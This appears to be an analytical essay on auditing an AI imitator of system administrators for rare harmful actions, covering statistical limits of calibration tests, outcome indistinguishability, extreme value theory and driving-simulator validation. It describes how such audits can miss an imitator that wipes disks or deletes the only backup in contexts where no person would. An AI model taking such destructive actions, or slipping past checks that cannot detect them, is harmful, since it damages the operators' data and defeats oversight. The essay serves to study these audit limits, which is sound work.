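The auditor wants an interval for h(a|x), the probability that people would wipe the disk in the next context. *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (Barber, 2020) studies intervals that need no assumptions about how people behave. Their guarantee is fairly weak, since an interval only has to contain the true probability 95 percent of the time, averaged over contexts, for every possible human distribution. Barber proved that if contexts never repeat, any such interval must also contain the outcome 95 percent of the time, where the outcome is 1 if the person wipes the disk and 0 if not.

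The proof turns slips into triggers:

1. Start in the world of slips. Draw an enormous list of contexts and make each one a trigger with probability 1 in 10,000.
2. Treat the list as a world of its own, where every context comes from the list. The true probability in each context is now 0 or 1. The guarantee covers this world too, so the interval must contain that 0 or 1 at least 95 percent of the time.
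3. If the list is long enough, the record will almost never include the same context twice. The data then look exactly as they would in the world of slips.
4. The method therefore produces the same intervals in the world of slips, and they contain the next outcome just as often.

*Distribution-Free Conditional Median Inference* (2021) uses a similar proof for medians. It concludes that without assumptions, nobody can estimate such quantities more accurately than they can predict the next outcome.

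Since the outcome here is nearly always 0, the interval must include zero at least 94.99 percent of the time. The auditor therefore almost never gets a lower limit above zero, which she needs to put a maximum on the overestimation ratio in a given context. She can get one for the average human rate over all contexts, since 100 wipes in a million decisions imply a rate above 8 × 10^-5.

An upper limit is easier to get. If the average probability of wiping is 10^-4, the probability can exceed 0.002 in at most 5 percent of contexts, or the average would be higher. An interval from 0 to 0.002 is therefore valid in both worlds. Barber's results show that a valid interval must have an average length of at least 10^-4/(2 × 0.05) = 0.001, however long the record is, so this one could be shortened by at most half.

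Comparing a log of human decisions with a log of the imitator's is no easier. *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2018) considers tests of whether two sources behave alike in every context, when contexts vary continuously and so never repeat. A test that raises a false alarm at most 5 percent of the time for every pair of sources that match also detects a difference at most 5 percent of the time for any pair that differ, so it has no useful power.

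Their proof takes any test for a difference between people and the imitator and encodes each action in its context. Every context contains numbers with many digits, such as the exact time a ticket arrived, and the proof replaces the last few digits with a code for the action that followed. The change can be too small to affect the test, but the context now determines the action, whoever takes it. People and the imitator therefore match in every context of the altered data, so the test may reject at most 5 percent of the time. Since the altered data are almost identical to the originals, the test can't reject the originals more often either.

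Shah and Peters note that the problem becomes testable when the tester knows one of the conditional distributions. The auditor knows the imitator's, because she can look up its probabilities. She can therefore detect some differences, but not triggers she has no way to recognize.

A tester may not need a guarantee for every context. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, asked instead for one in every sizable group. In their example, a doctor who predicts a range for how far each patient's blood pressure will fall could be right 95 percent of the time overall and still be wrong about every patient under 25.

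Making the ranges wide enough for 99.5 percent accuracy overall ensures 95 percent accuracy in every group with at least a tenth of the patients. Even if all the errors fell in one such group, they would affect at most 5 percent of it. Barber and colleagues proved that no assumption-free method can do essentially better if the groups can be any sets of patients and no two patients are identical. *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025) still lists results of this kind as fundamental limits.

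The ranges can be narrower if the groups come from a simple family, such as age bands. Barber and colleagues measure simplicity by the *VC dimension*, the largest number of patients that the family can divide in every possible way. For a million held-out cases and groups of at least 10 percent, the VC dimension must be well below about 500, ignoring an unknown constant.

### Checking the imitator's probabilities in groups

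The auditor can conveniently group contexts by the imitator's own probabilities. She takes a million fresh decisions and looks up the probability that the imitator would wipe the disk in each. Within each group, she adds up these probabilities to get the expected number of wipes, then compares it with the number of disks people actually wiped. This tests whether the imitator is calibrated. The grouping doesn't depend on what people did, so she isn't choosing groups after seeing the results.

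| Imitator's probability of wiping | Decisions | Wipes expected | Wipes by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-6 | 693,000 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 10^-4 | 300,000 | 30 | 6 |
| 10^-2 | 7,000 | 70 | 95 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 100.7 | 101 |

The total is almost exactly right, but the imitator is wrong about where the wipes happen. In contexts where it gave a probability of 10^-4, people wiped six disks instead of 30. If the imitator were right, a count that low would occur about once in ten million tries. Six wipes put the human rate in this group below 4 × 10^-5, so the imitator overestimates it by a factor of at least 2.5. Where it gave a probability of 10^-6, there were no wipes, but she can learn almost nothing from that because even if the imitator were perfect, there would be none half the time.

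Pooling actions as well as contexts makes it possible to test much smaller probabilities. Suppose that in every decision the imitator gives a probability of about 10^-6 to each of 1,000 different commands, one of which deletes the only backup. A million decisions then involve a billion predictions, and if these are right on average, people should use the commands about 1,000 times in total. That is enough to check the average to within a few percent. But if people never deleted the only backup, the expected count would fall only from 1,000 to 999. The probabilities can therefore be right on average even when the one for deleting the backup is far too high.

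An imitator that gives wiping a probability of 10^-4 everywhere passes the calibration test in the world of triggers too, because people do wipe a disk in one context in 10,000. To catch it, the auditor has to divide the contexts further, for instance by type of ticket or time of day. *Multi-calibration* requires the imitator to be calibrated within every group in a fixed collection. The error is obvious if one of the groups is "tickets about retired servers" and those are the triggers, but the imitator still passes if no group matches the triggers.

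### Comparing similar contexts

Jitkrittum, Kanagawa and Schölkopf (2020), in *Testing Goodness of Fit of Conditional Density Models with Kernels*, replace fixed groups with a kernel that measures how similar two contexts are. For a yes-or-no action, a simplified version of the idea is to average

k(x, x′) × (y − m) × (y′ − m′)

over all pairs of decisions. Here k is the similarity of the two contexts, y is 1 if the person wiped the disk and 0 if not, and m is the imitator's probability. The primes mark the other decision in the pair. If the imitator is right in every context, the average is zero apart from chance. If it gives too little probability in a cluster of similar contexts, the two differences tend to be positive together and the average rises.

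Suppose all the triggers are tickets about the same old storage system. The 100 wipes then form 4,950 pairs of similar contexts, and the test should reject an imitator that assigns a probability of 10^-4 in every context. If the triggers have nothing in common that the kernel can measure, the wipes look as scattered as slips.

The published tests are for continuous outcomes, though Jitkrittum and colleagues say they can be extended to discrete ones. Under certain technical conditions, the tests detect any fixed difference once the record is long enough. This doesn't contradict the argument about triggers, because for a record of any given length, some differences are too finely scattered to detect.

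One of their two tests also reports the contexts where the model fits worst. It uses 30 percent of the data to find these contexts and the rest to run the test. In simulations, this test was good at detecting an error confined to one region, while the other was good at detecting a slight error spread over all contexts. The first test therefore seems better for auditing rare actions, but it still requires examples of the action.

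### Passing a fixed family of tests

If the auditor can't rule out every possible error, she can at least say exactly which tests the imitator passed. Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, turn this into a formal standard. It starts with a fixed family of tests, each of which takes a context and an outcome and either accepts or rejects the pair. A predictor meets the standard if, for every test A in the family,

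|P(A accepts a real outcome) − P(A accepts a simulated outcome)| ≤ ε

The real outcome is what happened in that context, and the simulated one is a draw from the predictor's probabilities.

Dwork and colleagues imagine a medical board auditing a program that predicts five-year survival. The board receives patient files with either real or simulated outcomes. They consider four levels of access:

- The board sees only the files and outcomes.
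- It also sees the predicted probability for each patient in the sample.
- It can ask the program about any other patient.
- It can read the program's code.

If the board sees only the files and outcomes, meeting the standard is closely equivalent to having the right average in every group of a related collection. If the board also sees the predictions, meeting the standard is equivalent to multi-calibration.

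A developer can build a predictor that meets the standard for any fixed family of tests. She starts with any predictor, looks for a test in the family that it fails, corrects the error and repeats. Dwork and colleagues prove that this process ends after a limited number of rounds. If the board sees at most the sampled predictions, the size of the finished program depends on the tests and on ε, but not on how complicated the real world is.

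If the board can query the program about other patients, meeting the standard can take far more computation, under plausible assumptions about which problems are computationally hard. Dwork and colleagues see this as a reason to give auditors that access, since the access allows much stronger tests with the same computing power. In the administrator case, for instance, an auditor could change one line of a ticket and see whether the imitator's probability of wiping the disk rises sharply.

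A predictor can meet the standard and still give wrong probabilities. Dwork and colleagues describe a world in which an outcome is certain for half the population and impossible for the other half, and no efficient computation can tell the halves apart. A predictor that gives everyone a probability of one half passes every efficient test in that world. They acknowledge that a developer can end up with an incorrect model whose errors no efficient inspection can detect.

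The choice of ε matters as much as the choice of tests. Suppose the family includes a test that accepts a decision only if the situation is a trigger and the disk gets wiped. It would accept 10^-4 of the human decisions and 10^-8 of the decisions by an imitator that wipes the disk with probability 10^-4 in every situation. These rates differ by about 10^-4, so the imitator would fail only if ε were smaller than that.

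### Asking a second person

The impossibility results assume that contexts don't repeat, but the auditor can repeat some of them herself. She could take the 100 contexts in which someone wiped a disk, remove the decision, and give each one to a different administrator. In the world of triggers, all 100 would wipe the disk again. In the world of slips, there is a 99 percent chance that none would. The expected share of repeated wipes is

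(average of h²)/(average of h)

with both averages taken over contexts. It is 1 for triggers and 10^-4 for slips, so a hundred second opinions can settle a question that a million single decisions couldn't. This works only for actions that the record contains. Nobody in the record deleted the only backup, so there is no such context to hand to a second person.

Contexts can also repeat naturally if the auditor defines them by only a few features, such as the type of ticket and the type of server. If there are only a few possible contexts, she can study each one separately, which *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes as straightforward.

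*Distribution-free inference for regression* (Lee and Barber, 2021) studies the case in between. If there are M equally common contexts and n decisions, narrow intervals are possible without assumptions as long as M is well below n², even if most contexts never appear in the record. The method relies on contexts that occur at least twice. When a context occurs exactly twice, the product (y₁ − m)(y₂ − m) is on average (h − m)², so it estimates the imitator's squared error even when h is unknown.

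The length of Lee and Barber's intervals is roughly proportional to M^(1/4)/n^(1/2), where M is the number of contexts and n is the number of decisions. With ten million contexts and a million decisions, this is about 0.06, leaving out constants. An interval of that length can be useful for common actions, but not for one with a probability of 10^-4.

*Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) uses pairs of answers to train the model itself. The model learns to predict one person's answer to a question when given another person's. If its probabilities are already correct, the other answer doesn't improve its prediction. Given that someone else wiped the disk, a well-trained model would keep its probability of a wipe at 10^-4 in the world of slips but raise it to one in the world of triggers. The size of this change shows how far the model's original probabilities may be from the truth. The paper proves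 that a calibrated model of pairs can provide confidence intervals for the true probabilities, and reliable tests for answers that people never give.

Giving one context to many people doesn't show how random each person's choice is. Suppose the auditor shows the same ticket to 200 administrators and four of them wipe the disk. Each of the 200 may have had a 2 percent chance of doing so, or four of them always would and the rest never would. She can't tell which by asking them again, because they will remember the ticket and their first answer, which makes it a new context.

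The distinction matters over a whole session, but not for a single decision by a randomly chosen administrator, where the probability is 2 percent either way. If two tickets of this kind arrive in a row, an administrator whose choices are random wipes both disks with probability 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004. If the choice depends entirely on the person, the probability is 0.02, or 50 times higher. An imitator of a whole session should therefore use its earlier actions as evidence about what kind of administrator it is imitating.

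### Does a single context have a human probability?

A sufficiently good predictor might leave no probabilities to match. Given complete information about an administrator and her situation, it might predict with near certainty that she will restart the server. A quantilizer built on that prediction would have almost no other action to choose from. A less accurate predictor would give other actions some probability, but this would reflect the predictor's lack of information more than anything about the administrator.

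Records can't settle whether people are really random because, as Dwork and colleagues point out, observed outcomes don't show whether the true probabilities are all 0 or 1. *On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) surveys many meanings of an individual's probability and distinguishes two approaches. One starts with frequencies in a group and applies them to the individual, which requires choosing a group. The other starts with probabilities for individuals and checks them against what happens in groups. The calibration test takes the second approach, and its result depends on what information the probabilities are supposed to use.

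Suppose administrators wipe the wrong disk with probability 9.1 × 10^-4 after a bad night's sleep and 10^-5 otherwise, and one night in ten is bad. For someone who sees only the ticket, the probability is 0.1 × 9.1 × 10^-4 + 0.9 × 10^-5 = 10^-4. An imitator that gives 10^-4 is right if the context is the ticket alone, but if the context includes how the administrator slept, its probability is ten times too high on most days. The right probability also depends on the population. If a tenth of the staff are trainees who make this mistake with probability 9.1 × 10^-4, and everyone else makes it with probability 10^-5, then 10^-4 is right for the staff as a whole but ten times too high for the experienced members.

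The designer of a quantilizer could deliberately average over some details of the situation, asking what the administrator would do if the options came in a different order, the room were slightly warmer, or a random word had just crossed the administrator's mind. This gives a spread of actions even if each action is predictable once the details are fixed. The difficulty is choosing details that shouldn't affect the decision. Changing the order of the options is probably harmless, but changing the age of the server might change whether wiping it is right. The auditor also has to test people under the same variations, or she will be comparing the imitator with a different distribution.

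Missing information can make an imitator dangerous even when its probabilities are right for the information it has. Suppose the triggers are phone calls in which a manager asks the administrator to wipe a disk, but the calls are not in the record and the imitator has no access to them. Given only the ticket, the human probability of a wipe is 10^-4, and an imitator that matches it passes every test based on the tickets. But it will wipe disks that nobody asked it to wipe. To fix this, the company has to give the imitator access to the calls or have it ask a person before it wipes anything.

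## Can near misses and population records reveal the human tail?

When the record contains no example of an action, the auditor can still estimate how often people take it by extrapolating from milder versions in the record or by finding someone else's records that cover far more behavior. Road safety researchers have tried both, and they can check their estimates against police crash records.

### Extrapolating from near misses

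Suppose a camera at a road junction measures the *time to collision* whenever two cars approach each other. This is the number of seconds until they would hit if neither changed speed or direction. In a few weeks the camera records no crashes, but 100 near misses with a time to collision of less than one second. A near miss at 0.7 seconds is 0.3 seconds below the one-second threshold, and a crash would be a full second below it.

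*Extreme value theory* describes how such excesses are distributed. As Belzile and Davison (2026) explain in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, under mild conditions the excesses over a high enough threshold approximately follow a *generalized Pareto distribution*. The probability that an excess is larger than y is then

(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale and ξ sets the shape of the tail. If ξ is positive, the tail falls like a power law, as in the heavy-tailed distributions that make missing mass easier to estimate. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ). If ξ is negative, no excess can be larger than σ/|ξ|.

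Suppose the 100 excesses have a mean of 0.2 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.183 seconds. The distribution's mean is σ/(1 − ξ) and its variance is the square of the mean divided by 1 − 2ξ. Matching both gives

ξ = ½(1 − 0.2²/0.183²) ≈ −0.1

σ = 0.2 × (1 + 0.1) = 0.22

The probability that a near miss becomes a crash is then (1 − 0.1/0.22)^10 = 0.0023, or about one in 430.

This estimate depends heavily on ξ, which is hard to measure. With N excesses, the usual maximum-likelihood estimate of ξ has a standard error of about (1 + ξ)/√N. The table keeps the mean excess at 0.2 seconds and varies ξ. The intervals include only the uncertainty in ξ.

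| Shape ξ | Crashes per near miss | 95% interval from 100 near misses |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0 | 0 to 0.06% |
| −0.2 | 0.013% | 0 to 0.5% |
| −0.1 | 0.23% | 0 to 1.1% |
| 0 | 0.67% | 0.016% to 1.7% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 0.18% to 2.3% |

When the shape parameter ξ is below −0.25, the fitted distribution ends before the point where the cars touch, so the estimated crash rate is zero. With 10,000 near misses and ξ = −0.1, the interval would narrow to 0.17–0.30 percent.

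The estimate also depends on the threshold. If it is too high, few excesses remain to fit, and if it is too low, the fit includes ordinary driving that may follow a different pattern. Belzile and Davison review more than 40 ways to choose it. According to *Automated threshold selection and associated inference uncertainty for univariate extremes* (2023), analysts usually treat their chosen threshold as if it were known, which can make their intervals misleading.

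### Predicted and observed crashes

In an early test, Songchitruksa and Tarko's *The Extreme Value Theory Approach to Safety Estimation* (2006) predicted right-angle collisions at 12 junctions with traffic lights. The predictions fell within the range consistent with past crash counts at seven junctions, but had large variances. *Innovative non-crash-based safety estimation* measured near misses by the time between one car leaving a spot and another entering it. In a simulation based partly on real data, a few weeks of these measurements gave estimates about as precise as three years of crash counts.

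In a more recent study, *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026) extrapolated from simulated near misses to crashes. They ran a driver model, trained on more than 1,000 hours of traffic from 19 countries, for five simulated hours at each of five junctions in Leeds. When they fitted each hour separately and averaged the results, all five predictions fell within the 95 percent intervals around the observed crash rates, compared with three when they pooled the five hours before fitting.

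This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the police recorded only 17 crashes at the five junctions in three years, so the intervals are wide. A guess of 1.2 crashes a year at every junction would also have fallen within all five intervals. Its average error would have been 0.65 crashes a year, compared with 0.61 for the hourly fits. However, nobody could have chosen 1.2 without seeing the crash records.

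The published formula also appears to omit the number of near misses per hour. It multiplies the crash probability for one near miss by the number of hours in a year. Belzile and Davison suggest using at least 20 excesses for a fit. If Liu and colleagues followed that guideline and used the formula as printed, including the missing factor would raise the prediction for the most dangerous junction from 4.25 crashes a year to at least 85, compared with an observed rate of 2.67.

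The driver model also crashed on its own during the simulations, and Liu and colleagues tried using those crashes directly to estimate yearly crash rates. At the most dangerous junction, the estimate was 47,304 crashes a year, about 18,000 times the recorded human rate. At another junction it was 1,752, and at the other three it was zero. Yet the model matched people closely on common behavior, since its times to collision had a KL divergence of only 0.025 from field measurements at other junctions.

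The assumed tail can also determine the result when researchers simulate driving directly. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) compared a model with normally distributed variation to one with a power-law tail. The normal model's crash rate was significantly lower than the real rate, while the power-law model's did not differ significantly from it.

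### Forecasting a language model's rare behavior

Language models allow a stricter test of extrapolation because researchers can measure the tail after predicting it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) studied the probability that a query would elicit a particular harmful output. After testing 100 to 1,000 queries, they tried to predict the highest such probability among tens of thousands.

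Jones and colleagues assume that each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln p by a constant, where p is the probability that the most dangerous queries reach. Suppose one query in 100 reaches a probability of 10^-6 and one in 1,000 reaches 10^-4. Then −ln p has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. Reducing it by another third gives 6.1, so one query in 10,000 should reach about 0.2 percent. A further third gives 4.1, so one in 100,000 should reach about 1.7 percent. They fit this relationship to the ten highest probabilities in the test set.

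For specific harmful outputs, the new method's forecasts of the highest probability were wrong by a factor of about 50 on average, compared with more than 200 for a log-normal curve fitted to all the test queries. The new method underestimated the probability 34 percent of the time, and the log-normal curve did so 72 percent of the time. The new method became more accurate with more test queries. When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000, 86 percent of its forecasts were within a factor of ten.

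They got much smaller errors, a factor of about 1.5, when they sampled whole responses from one model and checked them for a key term. That task was probably easier because the relevant probabilities were already large enough to measure with a few hundred samples per query.

These results come from a few models that are now old, and from forecasts covering at most 1,000 times as many queries as the test. The test and deployment queries also came from the same source, so the experiments don't show what happens when users start asking different things.

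An auditor could use the method on an imitator, but not directly on people. Jones and colleagues could see how close each query came to producing the behavior, even when the behavior didn't occur. An auditor studying a person's decision sees only what she did, and needs some other measure of how close she came to doing something worse.

### Actions that are not extremes of anything

For crashes, time to collision provides that measure. *A Unified Probabilistic Approach to Traffic Conflict Detection* (2024) states the underlying assumption that collisions are the most extreme traffic conflicts. *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) adds that the process must be smooth enough to extend to levels nobody has observed.

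An auditor could try a similar scale for backups by counting how many copies remained after each mistaken deletion. Suppose the record contains 900 mistaken deletions that left three copies, 30 that left two and one that left a single copy. Each step is about 30 times rarer than the one before, so she would estimate the probability of mistakenly deleting the last copy at about 3 × 10^-8 per decision.

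The real rate in the running example is 10^-9. The difference could arise because the system asks for a second confirmation before it deletes a last copy, which breaks the pattern. She would then calculate that the imitator overestimates the rate by a factor of about 30 instead of 1,000. She would still detect the error but would greatly underestimate its size.

The scale doesn't help estimate how often people delete data deliberately. An administrator who wants revenge looks for the only backup, and we can't infer how many administrators want revenge from the number of careless deletions. Similarly, how often drivers brake late isn't evidence of how often someone rams another car on purpose. Some actions have no milder versions to extrapolate from. For example, if the company receives its first court order to hand over a server, the record contains no milder version of wiping every disk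 in response.

### Using records from a whole population

Crash records cover far more driving than any training set, and developers can use them to correct an imitator. Yan, Zou and colleagues did this for a two-lane roundabout in Ann Arbor, Michigan, in *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* (2023). They trained a neural network to imitate the drivers there, using recorded trajectories and a discriminator. By itself, the network reproduced ordinary driving accurately but produced far too many crashes.

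The researchers added a second network that changes the cars' movements whenever a crash is about to happen. They also added a rule that sometimes lets the crash go ahead, and they set its probability in two steps:

1. Start with one acceptance probability for all crashes, run the simulation, and multiply the probability by the real crash rate divided by the simulated one. Repeat until the rates agree.
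2. Adjust the probability for each type of crash. If rear-end collisions make up 60 percent of simulated crashes but 30 percent of real ones, halve their acceptance probability.

After about 15,000 simulated hours, the crash rate was 1.25 per 10,000 kilometers, compared with 1.21 in reality. The types of crashes also matched police reports from 2016 to 2020. Yan and colleagues had fitted the simulation to both quantities, so the agreement mainly shows that the fitting worked, though they present it as evidence that the simulation is accurate.

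The simulation wasn't fitted to crash severity, the distances between cars in near misses, or the time between one car leaving a spot and another entering it. It still matched the real distributions of these quantities well, which is better evidence than matching quantities it was fitted to. However, severity depends partly on crash type, which was fitted, and the near misses came from the same roundabout as the training data. An independent test would use crashes at a roundabout that played no part in the fitting.

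The correction was possible because crashes at this roundabout are fairly common. The crash rate per mile there is about 200 times the average that Yan and colleagues cite for human drivers.

Pooling records could likewise make up for the shortage of backup deletions. If 10,000 similar companies each log a million decisions a year, 10^10 in total, then at a human rate of 10^-9 their administrators delete a company's only backup about ten times a year. Ten years of complete reports would let the auditor measure the rate to within about 10 percent. She would also need to know how many decisions the companies made and whether they reported every deletion. She would still be measuring administrators in general, who may behave differently from the 200 that the imitator copies.

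### What realism benchmarks measure

Later researchers have mostly compared simulated drivers on shared benchmarks, the best known of which is *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (2023). The challenge's score estimates how likely the recorded human behavior is under the simulator, including speed, time to collision and whether a collision occurred, as *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) describes. Nobody can calculate the exact likelihood of a whole traffic scene, so the benchmark estimates it from histograms of simulated samples, according to *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026).

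The human data are too short to check a realistic crash rate. *BehaviorGPT* (2024) reports a test set of 44,920 scenes and simulates eight seconds of each, about 100 hours in total. Even if every scene had 128 cars moving at 25 miles an hour, they would cover only 320,000 miles. At one crash per million miles, we would expect about 0.3 human crashes. An apparent collision in the recordings may also be an error. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* reports that parked vehicles sometimes overlap in the data from the start.

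*Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) avoids the problem by assuming that people have almost no collisions. This is reasonable for finding simulators that crash much too often, but it can't distinguish one that crashes at the human rate from one that never crashes.

Short scenes can also miss errors that accumulate. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) ran simulators for longer and found collision rates of 0.35 percent for one learned model and 25 percent for another. But longer runs need a steady supply of new cars. *Long-term Traffic Simulation via Structured Autoregressive Modeling* (2026) points out that roads are emptier without them, which inflates scores for avoiding collisions.

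*Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) instead compares simulated crashes with real crash records, using the total variation distance between their distributions of crash types. This distance doesn't measure how often crashes occur, so a simulator could match the real proportions perfectly and still produce crashes 1,000 times too often.

### Totals without contexts

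Even complete outside records give only the total rate for each class of action. The roundabout simulation accepts every crash of a given type with the same probability, whatever led up to it. This adjustment corrects how many rear-end collisions happen, but doesn't make them happen in the same situations as real drivers' collisions.

The company could correct its imitator in the same way. If the human rate of deleting the only backup is 10^-9, according to industry records, and the imitator's rate is 10^-6, the company could allow one in 1,000 of the imitator's attempted deletions and block the rest. The imitator's overall rate would then match the human rate. But if people delete their only backup just after a failed restore on a full disk, and the imitator attempts it equally often in every context, the corrected imitator would still sometimes delete it in contexts where no administrator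 would.

More detailed incident reports would help if they recorded the circumstances, but the auditor would also need to know how often the same circumstances arose without an incident. Companies rarely have a reason to report those cases, such as a failed restore to which everyone responded sensibly.
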